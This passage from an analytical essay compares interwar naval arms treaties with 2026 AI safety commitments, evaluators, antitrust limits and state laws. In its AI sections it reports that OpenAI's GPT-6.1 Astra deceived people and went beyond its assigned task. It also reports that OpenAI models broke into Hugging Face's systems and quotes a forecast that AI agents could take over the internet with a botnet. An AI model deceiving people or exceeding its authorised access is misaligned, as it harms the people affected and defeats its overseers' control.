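The powers also took their time over scrapping ships. In March 1923, thirteen months after the signing, a member of the British Parliament asked how far each country had got. According to Hansard (1923), the official record of debates, the navy minister replied that the six-month time limit would start only when every signatory had ratified the treaty. His account of each country's progress was too long to read out, so the Admiralty evidently knew a good deal without inspectors.

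The pause in building is more impressive than the scrapping. After starting the *Nelson* and the *Rodney* in December 1922, Britain began no battleship until 1 January 1937. The United States and Japan began none for about sixteen years, from 1921 to late 1937. The treaty allowed France and Italy to start sooner, but even they waited until the 1930s.

Arms Control Wonk overstates the case when it calls this building holiday a fiction. Competition did move into heavy cruisers and submarines, but the cruisers were much cheaper and weaker than the battleships they replaced.

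In hindsight, the powers lost little by stopping. Hall argues that the battleship was already close to obsolete, since aircraft and submarines could sink one long before its guns came within range of an enemy. But most admirals in 1922 still thought battleships decided wars, so giving them up was a real concession.

The London treaty of 1930 required much less than the Washington treaty. Hall describes Washington as genuine disarmament and London as mere limitation. For the first four years, Britain and the United States kept their fleets of smaller ships well below the new caps. The caps may still have prevented a larger buildup, because in 1929 the two countries had been close to a cruiser race that would have taken them above those levels. Even so, Hall concludes that the caps did not genuinely constrain any of the three powers before the treaty expired. Britain and the United States could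 exceed them under the escalator clause once they wanted more ships, and Japan evaded them where it needed to.

If Downs and colleagues are right that deeper agreements are harder to keep, the capital-ship limits are the part of the naval system worth testing. They held for more than twelve years, until Italy began building two battleships in 1934 that secretly exceeded the tonnage limit.

### Inspectors and imposed treaties

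In their 1968 study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Richard Dean Burns and Donald Urquidi compared more than a dozen interwar arms agreements. They found few evasions of the naval treaties and no meaningful relationship between supervision and compliance. If anything, the agreements with the most elaborate inspection had the most violations.

| Agreement | How governments reached it | Supervision | What the study found |
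|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles limits on German forces (1919) | The victors imposed it | Allied inspectors, with occupation as a last resort | Many violations, some systematic |
| Washington and London naval treaties | Negotiation | None | Few evasions |
| Greek–Turkish and Soviet–Turkish naval protocols (1930, 1931) | Negotiation | None | No violations |
| Demilitarisation of Spitsbergen and the Soviet–Finnish frontier | Negotiation | None | No violations |
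| Demilitarisation of the Turkish Straits | Partly imposed | A commission with limited powers | Unsupported rumours |
| Rules for submarine attacks on merchant ships (1936) | Negotiation | None | Serious breaches once war began |

Burns and Urquidi attribute the difference to how each treaty came about. Governments mostly kept to limits they had negotiated, while Germany evaded limits it had never freely accepted.

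This is plausible, but the comparison cannot show whether inspection works. Versailles was the only treaty with strong inspection and also the only one that victors forced on a defeated enemy, so the study cannot separate the effects of inspection and force. The victors also had an obvious reason to send inspectors to a country they expected to cheat, much as cities send more police to districts with more crime.

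Versailles also looks worse because it had inspectors and because it demanded far more than the naval treaties did. Inspectors find and record violations, so a treaty with inspectors tends to leave a longer list of them. Versailles barred Germany from having any submarines, tanks or military aircraft, while the naval treaties let Britain and the United States keep the two largest navies in the world.

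The inspectors in Germany seem to have verified compliance well. Burns and Urquidi judge that their reports, along with those of military attachés, measured German violations with remarkable accuracy. French intelligence consistently overestimated the violations, which hardened France against revising the treaty. As late as 1930, German cheating had scarcely harmed the security of the former Allies. Inspection may therefore have helped to keep the violations small, though numerous. But the inspectors had no power to make Germany stop. They could only complain to its government and then refer the matter to a conference of Allied ambassadors.

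The submarine rules are a problem for the study's explanation. Governments had negotiated them freely, and most European naval powers had accepted them, but the United States abandoned them on its first day of war with Japan because it wanted to attack Japan's long supply lines. A government that has freely accepted a rule may still drop it when following it becomes too great a disadvantage.

The finding that there were few evasions also needs correcting, because Japan and Italy regularly built ships over the weight limits. Hall had already reported in 1982 that two classes of Japanese cruisers were some 3,000 tons too heavy, more than twice the excess in recent figures.

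The excess tonnage was still small compared with what the powers had given up. Japan's Myoko, Takao and Mogami cruisers, Italy's Zara class and its first two new battleships together weighed about 36,000 tons more than their governments declared. That is about 2 per cent of the capital-ship tonnage that the three largest navies gave up. The comparison is rough, because a ton of cruiser is not worth a ton of battleship.

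The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025), Michael Ellis's review of a book by the naval historian John Jordan, reaches a similar view. Ellis accepts that every power cheated on tonnage, but thinks that much of the cheating was legalistic bending of the rules and that no illegal class of ship upset the balance. He also writes that no power built more capital ships than its allotment. This is true of the 1920s, which Jordan's book covers, but not of France in 1935.

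So the study was wrong about how often navies broke the rules on individual ships, but roughly right that the breaches did not undermine the treaties.

### Why the treaties ended

A penalty for cheating could not have kept Japan in the treaty, because Japan left lawfully. The treaty would have had to forbid withdrawal, and Japan would very likely have refused to sign such a treaty in 1922. Agreements without penalties can also last. In 1930 Greece and Turkey promised to give each other six months' notice of any new warship. Their protocol had no inspectors or sanctions, and it outlived the Washington system, though it required much less of its signatories.

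In the repeated-game model, an agreement holds because its members can threaten to retaliate against one that leaves. Here, the threat would have been that the other powers would outbuild Japan. Burns and Urquidi think the American government could not make this threat in 1935 and 1936 because the public so strongly opposed rearmament. This is the best argument that a lack of enforcement ended the treaties, but a court or inspectors would not have supplied the missing threat.

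Japan's change of aims explains more about why the treaties ended. In 1921 all three of the largest naval powers wanted to save money. Burns and Urquidi argue that the system failed when Japan's leaders came to value an empire more than the savings. Hall and Andrade both find that naval conferences succeeded when the powers had no fundamental quarrel and failed when they did. In terms of the earlier model, Japan no longer gained from mutual restraint.

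But the treaties themselves helped change Japanese politics. Hall calls the 5:3 ratio a "disastrous mistake". It insulted Japan and undercut the moderate politicians who defended it. It also failed to give Britain and the United States superiority in the western Pacific, because they had agreed not to build the bases needed for it. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, admitted that the ratio was "a practical principle of easy application" and did not come from any calculation of what each navy needed. Andrade considers the fight over the London treaty a major factor in the militarists' victory over civilian government.

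The ratio served Japan well militarily, since it left the country secure in its own waters and off the coast of China. It mainly hurt Japan's pride, which gave opponents of the treaties a grievance that anyone could understand. But the right to an equal number of battleships probably would not have kept the Japanese army out of Manchuria. The depression had hit Japan badly, and the army had its own reasons for wanting territory.

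Britain and the United States also made it easier for Japan to leave by not building the ships the treaties allowed them. In May 1930 Congressman Fred Britten introduced a bill for 240,100 tons of cruisers, destroyers, submarines and carriers, costing more than $500 million, to bring the American navy up to treaty strength by 1936. Congress did not act on it. President Herbert Hoover opposed such programmes, and on 12 September 1931 the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee told reporters that "no wars are in sight". Six days later the Japanese army attacked in Manchuria. Arms Control Wonk notes that even in 1936, American plans did not aim to reach treaty strength until 1942.

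Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, blames the treaties for part of this, arguing that they encouraged politicians to expect further cuts, so new ships looked like a waste of money. Hall finds some evidence for this, especially in Britain, where the Treasury used each coming conference as an argument against building. Costlow also quotes the naval historian John Maurer, who thinks the slow start to rearmament tempted Japan to build a navy to rival the American and British fleets, and later to attack before they could catch up. The second point is supported by a Japanese government paper of September 1941, which warned that American naval power would overtake Japan's after the following autumn.

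Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation to London in 1930, disagreed. He said the treaty had not stopped anyone from building, and blamed the American failure to build on Congress and the president, who had the public behind them. Andrade agrees, pointing out that the London treaty allowed the United States to expand its fleet considerably. Burns and Urquidi add that without the limits on Japan, the gap between the two fleets might have been even wider. On balance, the failure to build explains Japan's confidence in 1941 better than it explains Japan's decision to leave in 1934, when the Japanese navy was demanding equality as a matter of principle.

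Costlow's more basic argument is that arms treaties record restraint that governments have already chosen. From 1919 Britain based its defence budgets on the assumption that it would not fight a great war for ten years. The US Congress wanted to balance the budget. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, said there was "no chance" of building the eight battleships and eight battlecruisers he had planned himself, and that he wanted to scrap the plan when he could. If all three governments were going to stop anyway, the treaty did very little, and a change of mind is enough to explain why it ended.

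Some of Costlow's evidence counts against this. When Katō asked naval leaders in Tokyo whether to accept 60 per cent, they replied that if the conference failed, a building race "far keener than at present" was inevitable. Britain had ordered four enormous battlecruisers in October 1921, two years after adopting its ten-year assumption. The claim that treaties merely reflect what governments want is also in some tension with the claim that this one stopped them from building ships they needed.

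The cruisers are the best evidence that the treaty itself had an effect. In the same years and with the same tight budgets, the same governments stopped building the ships the treaty limited and competed to build those it did not. They wanted to save money on cruisers too, so they met at Geneva in 1927, but they reached no agreement and the American programme nearly tripled. Restraint required both a shared wish to save and a deal that let each navy stop building without falling behind. Once Japan no longer wanted to save, the deal could not sustain that restraint.

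### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

Costlow's argument raises the same doubt about AI companies. A developer that holds back may be keeping a promise or doing what it would have done anyway.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

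This decision is hard to trace to a written promise. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives no figure for how much deception is too much. Jain said the model had not quite met the bar, but outsiders could not check where the bar was or whether it had moved. The company's pause in August over a different model, Astra, is better evidence that the framework matters, because OpenAI was responding to a threshold it had written down.

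Reputation probably played some part. Two months earlier OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and another incident with a model the company knew to be deceptive would have been very damaging. But OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it, and a company acting mainly to win credit would more likely have announced it first.

There was also political pressure at the time. By mid-September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had made new public commitments about slowing AI development, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). One day before signing the Joint Commitment at the White House, OpenAI confirmed that it was shelving the model. No public evidence shows that officials asked for the model to be withheld, and the timing of the confirmation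 depended on a newspaper, although the closeness of the two dates looks suggestive.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before. Customers therefore already had new models to buy. GPT-6.1 Astra's main attraction was supposed to be that it could handle tasks with less human help, and few businesses want to leave a model alone if it deceives people and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI announced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it was not without an improved model for long.

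The decision still cost OpenAI the money it had spent training a model it then could not sell. But safety, reputation and product quality all favoured shelving the model, and nobody outside the company can tell which was decisive. A harder test of restraint would be a model that customers badly wanted and that failed only a safety requirement they did not care about.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

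Anthropic's delay in November is closer to that test. The company put off *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from the teams that make its models more capable. Its existing models stayed on sale, so the delay will mostly hurt the company later, if a rival gets ahead.

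No binding commitment seems to have required the delay. In February, Anthropic had given up its promise to pause alone. There was no public sign that competitors had met the conditions in the promises that replaced it, or that Anthropic was far enough ahead of them for those promises to apply. Amodei presented the delay as a recent decision to hold the next generation of models to a higher standard than the company then met.

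He had made a looser commitment, though. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in September, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) treats the November announcement as a follow-up to that call. After arguing this so publicly, Amodei would have found it awkward to start the next large training run on schedule. Such a commitment has no enforceable text, but breaking it can still make a company's leaders look foolish.

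Amodei says that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. The account is flattering to Anthropic, Amodei has an interest in it, and he gives no figures. It does suggest that Anthropic expects to benefit from restraint, which makes the delay less of a sacrifice.

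Employees were also worried about the pace. In July 2026, 1,386 people working at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The statement said that every company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic then slowed down alone, at least briefly, so it is possible to resist that pressure. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's own staff pushed it to slow down.

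Government pressure looks like a weaker explanation, because Anthropic seems mostly to have been pressing the government instead. In the same essay, Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside evaluators and limits on the pace of development. He said Anthropic's voluntary steps showed that it believed in those principles, and a company that wants its rivals to face a rule has a reason to follow it first.

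Anthropic also had an ordinary business reason for part of the delay, because it wanted time to improve the security of its model weights, which are among its most valuable property. That does not explain why it stopped a training run, since it could have improved security while training the model. A real concern about risk, combined with a wish to influence rivals and legislators, fits the evidence best.

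Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect it to make little difference to everyone else. According to Lifland, they estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both judgements can be right, because one company can lose a good part of its lead while the industry hardly slows. Other developers continue training, and Anthropic's researchers can continue working with the models they already have. The estimate comes from a model of how AI progress will unfold, so it is less precise than it looks. Still, it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for a single six-week delay to matter much.

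A less dramatic measure may cause a longer delay. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies this rule in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress and finds that it would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about 37 days. This figure is not directly comparable with the two-to-three-day estimate, which concerns an earlier stage of AI progress. But a waiting period applies to every new model, so its effects can add up, unlike those of a single delay.

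Critics were unimpressed by the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. Gould and Bostock are also doubtful, because even the 60-day version Amodei suggested for the whole industry would gain about four months, well short of the extra year or two he had hoped for in September. Anthropic calls its own waiting period an experiment, which leaves it free to stop.

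## How AI companies differ from naval powers

Naval powers and AI companies have both made promises that nobody enforces, but the differences between them could make AI commitments fail in ways the treaties did not. Most of these differences make AI commitments less durable. The main exception is that companies, unlike governments, are subject to legislatures and courts.

| Difference | Naval treaties | AI commitments | Effect on AI commitments |
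|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Rivals could count ships and roughly estimate their weight | Developers mostly test their own models | Less durable, unless outsiders get good access |
| Speed | A battleship took about four years to build | A developer can update a model in weeks | Less durable |
| Authority | No court or legislature above the parties | Legislatures, courts, customers, staff and investors | More durable, if those groups want restraint |
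| Reciprocity | An exchange of promises | Mostly one-sided promises | Weaker under pressure, but one exit does not free the rest |
| Antitrust law | Did not apply | May forbid rivals to agree on a slowdown | Less durable |
| Membership | Five powers with most of the world's naval strength | Chinese and open-weight developers outside most joint commitments | Less durable |

### Measuring a ship and testing a model

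A model's capability is harder to establish than a ship's weight because testers have to get the model to demonstrate it. The same model may do much better if they reword the task, give it better tools or more computing power, or let it try again. A failed test therefore shows only that the model did not succeed under those conditions.

Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 1 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent. If its developer makes 100 attempts, the chance of seeing no success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Customers who made 10,000 attempts could expect about 100 successes. More testing would reduce the risk of missing the capability, but it costs money and may delay the release. The developer usually decides when to stop testing.

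Errors of this kind favour the developer. A British estimate of an Italian battleship's weight could be too high as easily as too low, but a short or half-hearted series of tests makes a model look safer than it is. (An unrealistically easy test can mislead in the other direction.)

AI companies have begun to offer a kind of access that the naval powers never gave one another. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, so they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this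 a "great idea" and said his company would do the same. By November, Amodei wrote, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

Naval attachés worked for rival governments and saw mostly what their hosts let them see. Independent evaluators of AI companies have no competing product to improve, which eases the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections reveal secrets. But unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisor, a company that invited evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave. If evaluators keep their access and can publish unfavorable findings, outsiders may eventually know more about AI companies' compliance than the naval powers knew about one another's tonnage.

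### Building times and warning times

The Washington treaty required two years' notice of withdrawal, about half the time a rival needed to build a battleship. AI models can follow one another much faster. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 and announced its successor in November. If a rival company needed six months to develop a comparable model, three months' notice would cover the same share of its development time. Notice could therefore still work for AI, but Anthropic's rules, for example, require none before a change takes effect. Shorter notice would also give legislators less time to respond, and faster AI development does not make them work faster.

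Late detection did fairly little harm in the naval case. Britain learned the *Gorizia*'s real weight more than four years after Italy completed the cruiser, but the ship was still overweight and had years of service left. If someone discovered after four years that an AI company had skipped a safety test, the model would be obsolete and any harm it had done would be long past.

In the repeated-game model, an agreement can survive a fast technology because rivals can retaliate quickly too, but it is in trouble if the technology speeds up and detection does not. Amodei argues that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This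 is one executive's forecast, but if it is roughly right, a year-long investigation into a breach would finish too late to prevent the worst consequences.

The speed of AI development can make restraint easier. A company can take a model off its own servers within a day, whereas a navy expected to keep a battleship for twenty years. A company can also make up for a short pause more easily than a navy could make up for a missed generation of ships.

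### Legislatures, courts, staff and investors

Congress could bind every American AI developer with one law, whereas no legislature could bind both Japan and the United States. California already requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Courts can also make companies pay for harm. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that new AI laws should not weaken this liability, and that companies should be responsible when they fail to take reasonable care.

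Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks it is not enough on its own. One reason is that a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of damages is a weaker deterrent against the largest disasters. An injured person could also cite a developer's own framework as evidence of what reasonable care required. That gives the developer a reason to keep any clear promise it makes, but also to word its promises vaguely.

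AI company employees have mostly pressed for more caution. Signatories of the July statement asking for ways to slow AI development included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). In Japan, by contrast, the officers of the fleet faction wanted to escape the treaty's limits. AI company staff do not always win the argument. Basu describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. But those warnings became public within months, while historians had to wait for the archives to learn what many naval officers had advised.

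Investors can give AI companies reasons both to keep going and to pause. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company valued on such growth has a strong reason not to stop for long. However, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced its training delay. This is weak evidence against the idea that investors will immediately punish any restraint, since it covers only one morning and the shares had dipped below their offer price the week before. Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

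These outside authorities must favour restraint themselves to make commitments more durable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that in September President Trump rejected calls for regulation and asked why industry leaders wanted rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". His government had the most power over the leading American developers, and it was mostly encouraging them to press ahead.

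### The slowdown proposals of 2026

The naval powers exchanged promises, whereas most AI developers have simply announced theirs. The White House accord of September 2026 looks more like a bargain because six rivals signed the same text. However, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories committed to the accord's measures whether or not these ever became law. None of its four points makes one company's duties depend on another's conduct.

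Japan's notice of withdrawal ended the Washington treaty for every signatory, whereas one AI company can drop a one-sided promise without ending the others' promises. But a company that keeps such a promise gets nothing from its rivals in return, so it has less reason to keep it when doing so becomes harder.

The 2026 calls for a slowdown were attempts to get something in return. On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years and called on the major laboratories to slow down or pause. After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, who compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear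 chain reaction" and thought survival depended on coordination.

Amodei turned these appeals into a plan in his September essay. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and having outsiders confirm that they had done so. He said this did not require an end to training.

| Step | What it involves | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check each company's safety practices | Each company's own decision, until governments require it |
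| Coordination among democracies | Companies set common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress | Rivals' agreement and, for some measures, government support |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | China's cooperation and some way to verify compliance |

Anthropic could take only one of these steps alone. For the global step, ABC News reports that Amodei thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. Testing models before release, perhaps through an international standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be hardest. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but preserved each side's deterrent, and argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would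 give up relatively little strategic advantage.

The missile comparison also shows a weakness in the proposal. A limit that requires little sacrifice from the parties may not restrain them much, as happened with SALT II. Negotiators would also have to agree on how to measure the speed of AI progress, and nobody has a unit for it as simple as the ton.

Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for AI research. Parekh notes that Amodei proposes a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would bind Anthropic's rivals too. Amodei is willing to accept a delay four to six times as long if competitors share it. This suggests roughly how much reciprocity matters, although Anthropic may also lengthen its own wait after trying it out.

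Critics have questioned the motive for these proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the June appeal came days after the company reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Neither point shows that Amodei is insincere, but a slowdown that preserves existing positions benefits whoever is ahead, and the companies behind may come to resent it. Japan, which was held to 60 per cent of American tonnage, ended the Washington treaty.

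### The antitrust obstacle

AI companies that agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking competition law, whereas subscribers and shareholders could not sue a government for agreeing to build fewer battleships. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans any contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Lawfare explains that courts treat the plainest cases, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. A joint pause by AI laboratories would be a hard case. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised in June.

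A good motive may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law, because the test concerns competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering. AI companies might do better by arguing that common standards benefit the market itself by creating products customers can trust.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs allege that the companies made an agreement to coordinate a slowdown, largely on the day when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. The plaintiffs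 treat the employees' statement in July as an earlier stage of the same agreement, and argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money.

The plaintiffs object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object if a company slows down by itself, or if several ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. The case looks difficult to prove, since praising an essay in public is different from agreeing to hold back a product. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December. Even a weak suit can discourage cooperation, because a cautious company lawyer may advise against any conversation that could lead to another suit.

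Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work on safety. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because companies can do a lot of safety work separately or by sharing test methods. But Amodei's plan also includes joint limits on the pace of progress, which carry the greatest legal risk.

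An exemption also faces political resistance. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. Anthropic has also asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the antitrust laws allow. Guidance is quicker to produce than a law and less likely to shelter price-fixing. But it mainly covers what the regulators will leave alone, and private plaintiffs such as the subscribers could still sue. A waiver that blocked those suits would probably require an act of Congress.

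For now, antitrust law allows AI companies to make one-sided promises, but rivals can exploit these. The law also makes it risky for companies to exchange promises as the naval powers did.

### Developers outside the commitments

In 1922 the five Washington powers held most of the world's naval strength, and a new rival would have needed shipyards, gun factories and many years to challenge them. AI developers can catch up much faster. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei estimates that the leading American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

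Most Chinese developers have not signed the joint commitments made in Washington and Seoul, but many have made promises at home. Zhang and colleagues report that seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, promising to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025, five more companies signed an updated version, which called for better assessment of misuse in "frontier fields". That month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that could trigger restrictions on developing or releasing a model.

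Chinese law goes further than these promises in one respect. Since August 2023, providers of AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The assessments focus on political content, discrimination and reliability much more than on catastrophic risks. American and Chinese companies have made some similar promises to different audiences, but they have made hardly any to each other.

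Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They cannot recall a model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards. One such developer can therefore give everyone a capability that more careful companies decided to withhold. The Washington treaty barred its members from selling or giving warships to foreign navies, but the White House and Seoul commitments contain no similar ban on publishing weights.

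Amodei and Lifland draw different conclusions from America's short lead over China. Amodei wants American companies to slow down somewhat while the government keeps its controls on exports to China and seeks cooperation on safety. In November he welcomed a new hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Hughes also tried to show good faith in 1921 by putting American ships first on his scrap list. But he offered to scrap them only if Britain and Japan gave up theirs, whereas Lifland's pause would begin before China had agreed to anything.

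## Rules and institutions that limit evasion

The diplomats who drafted the 1936 London treaty had watched navies work around naval limits for fourteen years, and several of its clauses close gaps that navies had used. Legislators regulating AI have had less time to learn, but since 2025 they have turned some of the companies' own promises into legal duties. Each kind of evasion needs a different remedy. For example, an audit can expose a false report, but it won't find a violation at a company that has lawfully rewritten its policy.

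### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California acted first in the United States. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of models it uses internally. When the company releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within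 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

Each company decides what goes in its framework. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions, and public bodies then check what they report. The checking is the less developed part. SB 53 does not require an audit, and Ziosi and colleagues think California still has to build its capacity to evaluate models.

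Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the changes. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026, so the maximum penalty equaled less than half an hour of its revenue.

Other parts of the law may deter more. A developer cannot make a materially false statement about its catastrophic risks or its compliance with its framework, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. It also cannot punish safety staff for telling the attorney general about a serious danger or a violation. These employees see far more than a naval attaché could. However, legislators removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill.

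New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that, like California's, cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and its penalties rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones.

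The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with a binding law, the AI Act. Signatories write a safety framework, report on each covered model to the EU's AI Office, and in most cases bring in independent evaluators. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and under its timetable the European Commission could start imposing them in August 2026. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

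### Broad scope and regular review

The most direct way to prevent substitution is to limit the substitutes too. The 1930 treaty did this for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and the 1936 *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* dealt with ships that fell between classes. Germany had already built "pocket battleships", which carried 11-inch guns on a declared 10,000 tons and could outfight any cruiser. Until 1943, the 1936 treaty barred its members from starting ships of this kind or any other surface warships between 10,000 and 17,500 tons, except carriers. It also barred them from starting new cruisers with 8-inch guns.

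The drafters also dealt with convertible tenders. They widened the definition of a carrier to any ship "designed or adapted primarily" for carrying aircraft, which made it harder to pass off a near-carrier as something else. Governments had to list their support ships, state the purpose of each, and give four months' warning before converting one into a warship. Japan did not sign, although its tenders were the obvious target of these rules.

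Broad scope is also hard to agree on. The Geneva conference of 1927 collapsed over cruisers, and the Washington conference might have collapsed too if delegates had insisted on limiting them. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later.

SB 53 closes some of the gaps in the White House commitments. It covers models that a company uses only internally, and it counts the computing power used in later rounds of training, though not the computing power a model uses to answer questions. California's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whereas the Washington treaty called for a technical conference after eight years. But the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature may ignore.

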